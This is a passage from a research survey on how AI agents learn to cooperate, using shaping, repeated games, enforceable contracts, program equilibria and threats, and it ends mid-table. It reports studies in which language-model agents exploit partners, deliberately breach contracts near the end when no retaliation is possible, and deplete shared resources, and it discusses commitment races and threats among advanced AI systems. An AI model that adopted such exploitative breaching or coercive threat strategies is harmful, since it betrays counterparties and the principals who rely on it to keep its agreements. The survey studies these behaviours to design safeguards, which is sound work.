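In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep its co-player cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. By the end, the co-player cooperated almost all the time while the shaper almost always defected. As with M-FOS and DUOS, the co-player did worse than it would have under permanent mutual defection. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past play did not have the same effect.

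Shaping also helped both agents in Stag Hunt. Pairs of independent learners settled on the worse equilibrium in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a learner reached the better one and earned 3.96 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff, and it then led its co-player to cooperate. This result is weaker evidence because a selfish principal would have no reason to make that change.

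### Talking and teaching

Language models can also talk before they act, and even a non-binding word can create the trust they need to cooperate in a Stag Hunt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put four different models in a four-player version of the game. Without communication, the models never cooperated. When each could send a single word first, they cooperated 96.7% of the time.

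In a public goods game with punishment, agents chose how many tokens to put in a common pot, which was then multiplied by 1.6, and could pay to fine one another. Communication raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4, contributions reached 100% and payoffs rose slightly. But if four players share the pot equally, a multiplier of 4 returns each contributed token in full to its contributor, so a player gains nothing by withholding tokens.

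Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a curriculum of easier games. Agents that went through it earned 27.4% less in the final public goods game than agents with no preparation. The result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because nobody updated the models' parameters. Instead, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons after each game, and the researchers added them to the next prompt. The early games were three-round prisoner's dilemmas, where defection is the rational choice, and agents carried that lesson into a longer game where cooperation could have earned them more. The written lessons caused the harm, since payoffs rose above those of the unprepared agents when the researchers kept the games but replaced the lessons with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully".

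### Newer models in repeated games

Most 2026 studies of newer and larger models prompted finished models instead of training them against one another, so they show how the models behave before such training but not how it would change their behavior.

In a single round, newer models defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often. On a scale where universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1, the models averaged 0.07. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the average to 0.59. (Enforceable contracts, the subject of the next section, raised it further.)

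The benefit of repetition comes largely from reciprocity, which varies widely between models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them and measured how often each cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected. The difference between the two rates is a rough estimate of $r$, the responsiveness that makes cooperation worthwhile for a learner when $3gr$ exceeds 1. At $g = 0.9$, the shared game gives:

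| | After cooperation | After defection | $3gr$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.4 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% | 2.0 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.03 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.2 |

A selfish learner would have good reason to cooperate with either of the first two models, but not with the others. Training two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 against each other might therefore reinforce cooperation at first. It is less clear whether the cooperation would last, because an agent that always meets cooperators isn't rewarded for staying ready to retaliate.

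Newer models aren't consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Affonso attributes these differences to how companies train their models, but the data aren't enough to determine which part of the training is responsible. The frontier models played only once in each condition and only against fixed strategies, so their exact cooperation rates are uncertain.

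de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, also found strong reciprocity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous scripted partner and in 18% with an extortionate one. Like the people in Hilbe and colleagues' experiments, the models resisted extortion.

The two studies differ on whether models cooperate in the last round. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation dropped from over 54% in round nine to zero in round ten. In de Melo and colleagues' 20-round games, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if its generous partner also had a good reputation. GPT-5.2 always defected on generous partners at the end, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Different prompts may explain the disagreement, since de Melo and colleagues used a cover story and told the models about their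 partners' reputations. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) recorded cooperation of 89% to 95% through round 15 when models could talk and didn't know how long the game would last.

Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed every round. The average score was 0.32 when Tewolde and colleagues showed each model its new partner's recent history, and 0.23 when they added information about that partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history, which is the opposite of what a reputation system requires.

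### Selection is different from training

Competition between trained models can favour cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned more. In repeated games, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) found a similar result with strategies written by four Chinese models. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which competed in populations of 12 where successful strategies spread. Aggressive strategies made up a third of the starting population, but under the standard prompt they took over in 1% (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) of runs.

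These results are consistent with the drift to greed that Piche and colleagues found. In both simulations, reciprocal strategies already existed and couldn't change, so greedy ones did badly once the strategies they exploited became rare. Reinforcement learning changes the strategies themselves, and it can erode reciprocity before it becomes advantageous. A company that picks its negotiating agent from finished models might therefore end up with a cooperative one, but fine-tuning that model on the company's own profits might make it uncooperative.

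Models that behave well in games defined by payoff tables may not do so in richer settings. In OpenSocialJax's version of Harvest, Guo and colleagues found that teams of all eight models they tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, eventually exhausted the orchard.

Small changes in the setting can also affect whether models help one another. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent could give up a private reward and pay a fee to uncover a danger facing another agent. When scripted partners guaranteed that the help would succeed, GPT-5.6 Sol helped only when it stood to gain or break even. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of cases where helping lowered its own payoff, even though it correctly identified the more profitable choice. Without scripted partners, Fable 5 helped in 56% of episodes when there was no fee and in 6% when the fee was 0.15.

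## Contracts between agents

A selfish agent in the shared prisoner's dilemma might offer to cooperate if its co-player does too. In a single game, the co-player has no reason to believe the offer, because the agent still earns 1 more by defecting. The agent needs to make a commitment, which is a restriction on its own future actions that others can rely on. A commitment is credible if the agent will keep it, either because it has no other option or because breaking the commitment would leave it worse off.

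A contract makes commitments credible by attaching enforced consequences to terms that every party has accepted. This sets it apart from three similar things:

- A promise is only words. If it changes neither the agent's options nor its payoffs, game theorists call it cheap talk.
- A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, and it applies even to agents that never agreed to it.
- A changed reward, such as inequity aversion, is something a designer installs in an agent. Co-players don't have to agree to it and may not be able to check it.

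### A fine for defecting

Suppose both agents in the shared game sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the co-player does. For a payment of $f$, the agent's expected reward is

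$$1 + (3-f)q + (f-1)p$$

The slope in $p$ is $f-1$, so any payment above 1 makes the slope positive. Even independent learners that follow their own gradients would then learn to cooperate, and once they did, neither agent would pay anything. Both agents also gain by signing, since each earns 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

The contract has to bind both agents. If only one agent faces the fine, that agent cooperates and earns 0 because its co-player defects. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that payments that each agent commits to separately can't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later designs therefore often require every party to accept a contract before it takes effect.

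Contracts can also bind agents' actions instead of their rewards. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had each agent propose its next action and then decide whether to commit to the combined plan. If everyone commits, they carry out the plan, and if anyone declines, they all choose freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma without requiring agents to transfer rewards or read each other's programs.

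### When one side pays first

Commitment matters most when one agent must give something up before the other does. Suppose the agents in the shared game start with 1 each and move in turn. If the first agent cooperates, it drops to 0 and the second rises to 4. The second can then cooperate too, leaving both with 3, or keep its 4. A selfish agent keeps the 4, so the first agent never cooperates and both stay at 1. This is a simple form of the hold-up problem, in which a worthwhile exchange fails because whoever goes first can't make the other reciprocate.

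Here it is enough to fine only the second agent, as long as the fine applies only after the first has cooperated. With a fine of 1.5, the second agent earns 2.5 if it keeps the favour and 3 if it returns it. It should accept the fine, since it would earn only 1 without it.

Repeated dealings and reputation can also solve the problem, but Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, doubt that AI agents can rely on either. An agent that its operator can create or delete at will may have no lasting reputation to protect.

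### Contracts in Markov games

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extended this kind of contract to Markov games. The contract $\theta$ specifies a transfer $\theta_i(s,a)$ to each agent $i$ for every state $s$ and combination of actions $a$. The transfer is negative for an agent that pays, and the transfers always sum to zero. The contract may also include a one-off payment on signing.

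Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game. If all accept, agent $i$'s reward changes from $R_i(s,a)$ to

$$R_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a)$$

The agents can still take any action, but some actions now cost them more or earn them more.

Other ways of sharing reward do not combine prior agreement with conditions, as contracts do. Agents that can only give each other reward during play have no reason to reward help they have already received. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) studies exchanges of reward that apply regardless of what the agents do. In the shared game, each agent would have to give away more than a quarter of its reward to make cooperation worthwhile.

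Agreements that only bind actions have a different weakness, according to Christoffersen and colleagues. In the game Cleanup, no agent would agree to clean the river while the others ate the apples, because the cleaner would gain nothing. A contract with transfers can give the cleaner part of the other agents' reward.

Their main theorem assumes that every agent observes the full state, that only one agent proposes contracts, and that this agent can propose any contract with transfers up to $R_{\max}/(1-g)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. Under these conditions, the agents maximise social welfare in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where each agent's policy is a best reply from every state onwards. This rules out threats that an agent wouldn't carry out.

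The proof has four steps, which the shared game can illustrate:

1. Other agents reject any contract that leaves them worse off than no contract. The co-player earns 1 without a contract and the highest possible total is 6, so the proposer can get at most 5.
2. The proposer can reach this limit. It offers a contract that fines any departure from the best joint policy and charges the co-player its whole gain on signing. Here the co-player pays 2, which leaves the proposer with 5 and the co-player with 1.
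3. The co-player is now indifferent and might refuse. But the proposer could then offer it a tiny share of the gain, which it would accept. Since a still smaller share would always be better for the proposer, no offer would be its best, so refusal can't be part of an equilibrium.
4. Only a contract that maximises welfare can give the proposer this much without making someone else worse off.

The single-proposer condition matters because, if several agents can propose contracts at different times, one may use its contract to steer the game towards a state that strengthens its position in the next negotiation. In an example with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents sign a contract under which one cooperates and the other defects.

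The theorem also seems to require that agents vote as though their own vote were decisive. Tewolde and colleagues note that in their own contracting game, everyone rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. If all the others vote no, a single yes changes nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents also vote simultaneously, so the same equilibrium appears possible there without that assumption.

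### Learning which contract to propose

The experiments covered five games with two, four or eight agents: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game. In the traffic game, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars and loses 100 units of reward per time step, while each car loses only 1. The ambulance can transfer reward to the cars in exchange for letting it through.

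The researchers wrote the contract for each game and left one number for the agents to set. In Cleanup, it was the payment for each piece of waste removed, between 0 and 0.2. In Harvest, it was the fine for eating an apple with few other apples nearby.

Ordinary reinforcement learning found good contracts in the simple games but struggled in Cleanup with four or eight agents. An agent can't tell which contract to propose until it knows how everyone will behave under each one. The researchers therefore split training into two phases. Agents first played under randomly chosen contracts and learned the value of each contract. The researchers then froze this behaviour and trained the agents to propose and vote on contracts.

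With this method, contracting groups reached the highest possible welfare in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes, while selfish learners without contracts did not. In Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, contracting groups almost always did at least as well as agents under a central controller. Contracts can't beat a perfect controller, but a real one has to learn over every combination of actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish learners did best because the two rarely got in each other's way.

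These results show that agents can learn to price a contract whose form suits the problem, but not whether they can work out for themselves what a contract should cover.

### Contracts that language models write

Tewolde and colleagues asked each language model to propose a contract, had the players vote, and let them play under the winning proposal. On the scale from the previous section, where universal cooperation scores 1, models averaged 0.80 with contracts, compared with 0.59 for repeated play. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous.

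Wyse and colleagues tested a harder problem with CT-Bench, released in July 2026. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. A player must use up a chip of the matching colour to enter a red or blue square. Each player has two green chips for the neutral corners, but the rest of one player's chips are all red and the rest of the other's are all blue. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

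In the main experiments, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Nothing forced them to keep these promises, which created a hold-up problem. The 80 boards were of three kinds:

| Boards | Number | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 20 | neither player |
| **Mutually dependent** | 20 | both players, two chips each |
| **Asymmetric** | 40 | only Blue |

Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-3-235B, each played against a copy of themselves. Without contracts, pairs earned 77% of the highest possible joint score on average. Players broke 32% of their promises to pay, with rates ranging from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model.

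The researchers then let players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before moving:

- In a programmed trading contract, players list the squares they will pay for. The game transfers the chips automatically, and a player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
- In a natural-language trading contract, the negotiation itself serves as the contract. Another language model reads it before each move and decides whether it covers that move.
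- In a programmed points contract, a player that reaches the goal gives the other up to 20 points.

Programmed trading contracts worked best and raised the average joint score to 89%. On boards where the players depended on each other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with these contracts, 61% without a contract, and 46% with natural-language contracts.

Natural-language and programmed trading contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed help with four, so they still had to trade. They made about half as many further deals under natural-language contracts as under programmed ones. When they declined a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under programmed contracts. Having a contract that covered only some of the squares seems to have discouraged players from trading for the rest.

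On asymmetric boards, programmed trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. A deal can benefit both players. Suppose Red can finish alone in six moves, for 70 points, while Blue needs one red chip to finish and would score 0 alone. If Red supplies the chip, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75. If Blue then transfers 10 points to Red, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65. Without contracts, no model found an outcome that beat going alone for both players on any asymmetric board, and such outcomes remained hard to find under the trading contracts.

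Most of the models played each board only once with each kind of contract, and all are much weaker than the best current models. So the ranking of the three kinds of contract may not hold for stronger models.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

CT-Bench carries out contracts automatically once the players agree, whereas the parties in ContractSim, a test from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), have to choose whether to keep theirs. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played a customer and a caterer who negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then perform it over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries.

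The study compares them with three calculated policies:

- The compliant policy earns as much as it can while keeping to the contract, as far as chance allows.
- The exploiting policy is the best reply to a compliant partner. In this game, a caterer following it takes the money and delivers nothing.
- The conditionally compliant policy keeps to the contract until it sees a breach and then stops dealing. It resembles grim trigger in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

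The models negotiated well when the future was predictable. In the two most uncertain settings, ingredient prices varied, as little as half of an order might arrive, and stored ingredients could spoil. In the harder of the two, only 3 of the 9 pairings of models reached contracts that would benefit both sides on average if both complied, compared with 7 in the other. A simple negotiating program that made gradual concessions could find mutually beneficial contracts in the harder setting without seeing the other side's private information.

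To study contract performance separately, the researchers gave the models ready-made contracts and conditionally compliant partners. The models breached first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the final payment, which was due after the last delivery, when the caterer could no longer retaliate. This raised its average payoff to 366, compared with 344 for the conditionally compliant policy.

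The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. An analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' breaches as deliberate. Each model had instructions to maximise its own payoff, and a breach near the end carried no penalty, so the models were largely following their instructions.

When the researchers told models not to breach, or warned them that they could lose future contracts if they did, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both additions, customers' payoffs fell to about the level of the conditionally compliant policy, and caterers' payoffs fell well below it. The warning about future contracts was only a sentence in the prompt, and each game still ended after one contract. A principal that cares only about profit would have reason to leave such instructions out, so Sajja and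 colleagues conclude that agents will need real institutional incentives.

### Checking an action before it happens

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes a way to prevent breaches rather than punish them afterwards with fines or retaliation. An agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's access to everything the contract covers. To take an action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

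In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The contract caps travel spending at €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

Let $D(i,s,s')$ mean that action $i$ could lead from state $s$ to state $s'$, according to a model the parties have agreed on, and let $C(s')$ mean that $s'$ satisfies the contract. The agent's proof must establish that the model covers the action and that

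$$D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s') \quad \text{for every } s'$$

This has to hold for every compliant state $s$ that is consistent with what the agent can observe. If the agent has already committed €900, a booking that could cost up to €1,200 might bring the total to €2,100. No valid proof exists, so the booking doesn't go through.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the constraints hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. The Airlock releases the fee once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa is granted, and the client can't block the payment. Such an arrangement would have stopped ContractSim's customers from withholding the final payment.

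The guarantee holds only if the proof checker is sound, the Airlock runs as specified, and the model includes every effect an action could have. To protect the outside world, the Airlock's records must also be accurate, and the agent must be able to act only through the Airlock. For example, a booking service that reports a false confirmation could trigger payment for a hotel room that doesn't exist.

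The method is also better at preventing forbidden actions than at getting work done. If the agency's agent gives up after booking two nights, the Airlock eventually refunds the fee, but the family still doesn't have a complete trip. An honest agent may also fail if it can't find a proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems by computer but have not yet measured how often agents can complete useful tasks with this method.

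### Who enforces the terms?

The results above depend heavily on what happens to an agent that tries to break a contract:

| | Enforcer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Christoffersen and colleagues** | the game's reward function | the agent pays the agreed transfer |
| **Wyse and colleagues, programmed** | the game's software | the transfer happens anyway, or the agent scores zero |
| **Wyse and colleagues, natural language** | another language model | the judge decides whether the transfer is due |
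| **Sajja and colleagues** | the other party | the other party may stop dealing |
| **Ciliberto and colleagues** | the Airlock | the action doesn't run |

Outside a simulation, nobody can simply rewrite another company's reward function. An enforcer needs control over something the agent or its principal values, such as a deposit, and both sides must trust the enforcer. Anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties can verify the software running on it. The law generally doesn't recognise an AI agent as a person that can be held liable for a breach, but the people or companies behind it may be.

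Enforcing a contract can't fix bad terms. A travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, would pay out for a useless trip. Contracts can also be incomplete, either because they don't cover some situations or because their terms become impossible to meet. The theorem about Markov games avoids this problem by allowing a separate transfer for every state and combination of actions, but nobody could write down all of those transfers for a real business.

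Natural language allows a shorter remedy, such as a clause that lets the caterer make up a missed delivery the following week. None of the contracts that models negotiated in the main ContractSim experiment contained such a clause. Models added such clauses when prompted to consider contingencies, but the clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to satisfy.

#### Breaches that are hard to see

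An enforcer also has to know that a breach has occurred. In ContractSim, both parties see payments and deliveries, but only the caterer sees its stock, current prices and spoilage. A customer that receives too little food can't tell whether the caterer was unlucky or kept the money, so ending the contract deters cheating but also punishes caterers that were only unlucky.

The shared game shows what poor detection costs. Suppose an enforcer fines a defector with probability $d$ and mistakenly fines a cooperator with probability $e$. Cooperation is then the better choice if

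$$(d-e)f > 1$$

If the enforcer detects defection perfectly, any fine above 1 deters it. If the enforcer fines half of defectors and mistakenly fines a quarter of cooperators, the fine must exceed 4, a lone defector's entire payoff. No fine is large enough if defectors and cooperators are fined equally often.

#### Unequal outside options

An agent's outside option is what it can earn without a contract, and the agent will reject any deal worth less. In the theorem's equilibrium, every agent except the proposer gets exactly its outside option. In the shared game, the proposer gets 5 out of 6 even though the two agents have equal outside options, because only the proposer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

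Language models used such advantages inconsistently. In CT-Bench, Red had the better outside option on every asymmetric board, yet 49% of the programmed trading contracts on these boards gave both players the same number of squares. Points contracts were more lopsided, with only one player due to receive points from the other in 39% of cases on the same boards. Red did best when it made take-it-or-leave-it demands, which brought it a net 7.4 points on average.

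People outside a contract have no vote on it. In the pricing experiment described earlier, the two firms could agree that whoever charges the competitive price pays the other 0.11 per period. Each firm would then do better by charging the monopoly price, whatever its rival did, and customers would pay higher prices. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that credible commitments can support harmful coordination and make threats more believable, and suggest requiring outside approval for some contracts.

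Capping the transfers in a contract is one way to protect weaker parties. If the signing payment in the shared game can't exceed 1, the proposer gets 4 and the co-player 2, and the total is still 6. In other games, a cap may eliminate the gain that the parties would have shared. The cars in the traffic game lose time by letting the ambulance through, so if the cap is below what that time is worth to them, they refuse and the ambulance stays stuck. Bargaining theory offers other ways to divide the gain.

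## Commitments that depend on the other agent, and threats

A contract needs someone to enforce it. Agents that can read each other's code before they act may be able to cooperate without an enforcer, because each agent's program can make its cooperation depend on the other's code.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns a move. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a pair of programs in which neither player would do better by submitting a different program.

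The simplest cooperative program is "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". If both players submit it in a single round of the shared prisoner's dilemma, the programs match, both cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects. The player that switched then earns 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Switching therefore loses at least 2, so the pair is an equilibrium. A player can't gain by defecting because it can't change its own move without also changing its co-player's.

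Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Program games, like repeated games, have many equilibria, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a folk theorem for them too.

Requiring identical code is also brittle, because adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). Two fixes base cooperation on what the other program does instead of how it is written.

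#### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical logic. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots seem to be stuck waiting for each other, but Löb's theorem resolves the circle. If $\Box P$ means that $P$ is provable, the theorem is

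$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

Let $P$ be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other.

1. If $P$ is provable, each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so $P$ is true.
2. The logical system can prove step 1 itself.
3. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is therefore provable.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs don't need identical code, and a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A real program can't search through proofs forever, so Critch extended the theorem to agents with limited computation.

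#### Cooperating on simulation

A program could also run the other program to see what it does, but if both programs do this, the simulations never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its move. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually ends, after an average of 20 programs if $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move.

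If a co-player's program cooperates with probability $q$ against this one, the co-player's expected payoff in the shared game is

$$1 + 3\epsilon + (2 - 3\epsilon)q$$

At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the co-player earns 1.15 by always defecting and 3 by always cooperating. The method also works on code that is hard to interpret, because the program only has to run the code.

### Language models that read code

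These results are theorems about programs that people designed for the purpose, and there is little evidence from learning agents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Hutter in which reinforcement learners that were transparent to each other did not reach cooperative equilibria. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) reported no other known published machine-learning work on program equilibrium. One obstacle is that neural networks with very different parameters can behave identically, so a network can't easily use another's parameters. Language models, however, can read and write programs.

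Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand a strategy from its code. They showed models the code for 239 iterated prisoner's dilemma strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

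In a further experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten cycles, both copies in a pair saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs then played a ten-round game, in which each could read the other's current code. The prompts told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. All three types did best against the honest type, but exploited it only moderately.

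In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and most stopped examining the opponent's code and used variants of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat needs only the history of moves, so the programs' cooperation is weak evidence that readable code helps. A one-shot game would be a better test. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, the honest and deceptive types were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but the plain payoff maximisers came to dominate in the Coin Game.

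*Policy-Conditioned Policies*, from December 2025, relies more on learning. A language model repeatedly rewrites one agent's program to do as well as possible against the other's current code, using scores and error messages as feedback, then does the same for the other agent. The method quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games but was unstable in a foraging task. The agents had no conflict of interest in any of these tests. The finished programs don't read each other's code, because only the model that writes them sees it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a program that ignores its opponent is to defect, so this method would probably not produce cooperation there.

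### When both sides commit first

In Chicken, the ability to commit can make matters worse. As before, the drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If one driver visibly binds itself to staying on course, the other's best reply is to swerve. But if both bind themselves before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

A driver may still think committing is worth the risk. Suppose a driver that waits will swerve if the other has committed, and will otherwise get 4.67, the expected payoff when both randomise. If the other commits at the same moment with probability $c$, the expected payoff is $7(1-c)$ for committing and $2c + 4.67(1-c)$ for waiting. Committing is better whenever $c$ is below 0.54, so two drivers might both commit even if each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will.

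Programs that read each other can fail in this way too. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two assistants arranging a meeting between their principals. One principal prefers the first time slot and the other prefers the second. Each values a third slot exactly as much as the other's favourite, and prefers any of the three to not meeting. Each expects the other's program to give way to an unconditional demand, so both submit programs that insist on their own favourite slot, and they never meet.

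### The commitment race argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this danger could be general, and could apply to advanced AI systems that are able to modify themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some agents choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. They don't care whether another agent's past aggression created the options they now face.
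2. These agents can bind themselves, and others can detect or predict their commitments.
3. Such an agent gives way to a commitment it can't change whenever resisting would cost more.
4. An aggressive commitment therefore pays if it comes before the other agent's.
5. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has learned or thought much about the others.
6. Hasty commitments can be incompatible, and agents that can't withdraw them end up in a disastrous conflict.

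This is an argument, not a theorem or an experimental result, and Kokotajlo himself called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held".

A mandatory delay might slow the race to commit first. Agents would announce commitments that take effect only after a waiting period, and could withdraw them after seeing what others had announced. But the delay fails if an agent can bind itself outside the scheme, and agents could start a new race by committing in advance never to withdraw.

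Conditional commitments are another possible answer. A driver could commit to swerving if the other's program will swerve, and to staying on course otherwise. Two such drivers can get 6 each, and one that switched to always staying on course would crash. This works only if the two conditions are compatible and each driver can verify the other's in time. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing that the other has done the same.

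Mutual transparency would let agents inspect each other before committing, but it would also make aggression more rewarding, because a commitment can make another agent back down only if that agent can see it. An agent might therefore refuse to look at the other's commitments. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that agents should not simulate each other until they have committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the proposal, leaving only the claim that it could stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

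Premise 3 seems the most open to doubt. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. An agent that cared only about consequences would accept almost any offer, but people often end up with an equal split. An agent known to reject unfair demands gives others little reason to commit to making them. Two such agents can still clash if they disagree about what is fair.

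### Why carry out a threat?

A threat is a commitment to harm another agent unless it complies, even though the threatener would prefer not to carry out the harm after a refusal. Suppose two agents each have a payoff of 3. One demands a concession that would lower the target's payoff by 2 but raise the threatener's by only 1. Carrying out the threat would lower the target's payoff by 5 and the threatener's by 1.

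| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 3 | 3 |
| **Target complies** | 4 | 1 |
| **Target refuses, threat carried out** | 2 | −2 |

After a refusal, the threatener would get 3 by dropping the threat and 2 by carrying it out. It may still carry it out because its program requires it to, or because it wants future targets to believe its threats. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give similar reasons why someone might retaliate against an unfair commitment, and add that people's instincts about fairness and revenge can act as commitments. If the target refuses with probability $r$, a threatener that always carries out its threat after a refusal gets $4 - 2r$ on average, so making the threat is worthwhile only when $r$ is below 1/2.

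The same example shows that the ability to simulate another agent can lower welfare. If the target can't inspect the threatener's policy, it has good reason to refuse, and the two agents' payoffs total 6. If the target can simulate the policy, the threatener benefits from adopting one that will carry out the threat if the target refuses. The target foresees this and complies, which lowers the total to 5. Simulation supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes a threat credible that otherwise wouldn't be. The example doesn't show how common this is.

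### Making conflict less costly

If agents can't be sure of avoiding conflict, they might at least agree to make it less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider principals who send representatives to play a game for them and can change the representatives' instructions. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the old ones. The principals don't need to know how the representatives will play or how likely a conflict is.

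Their main example is the Demand Game, in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert.

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
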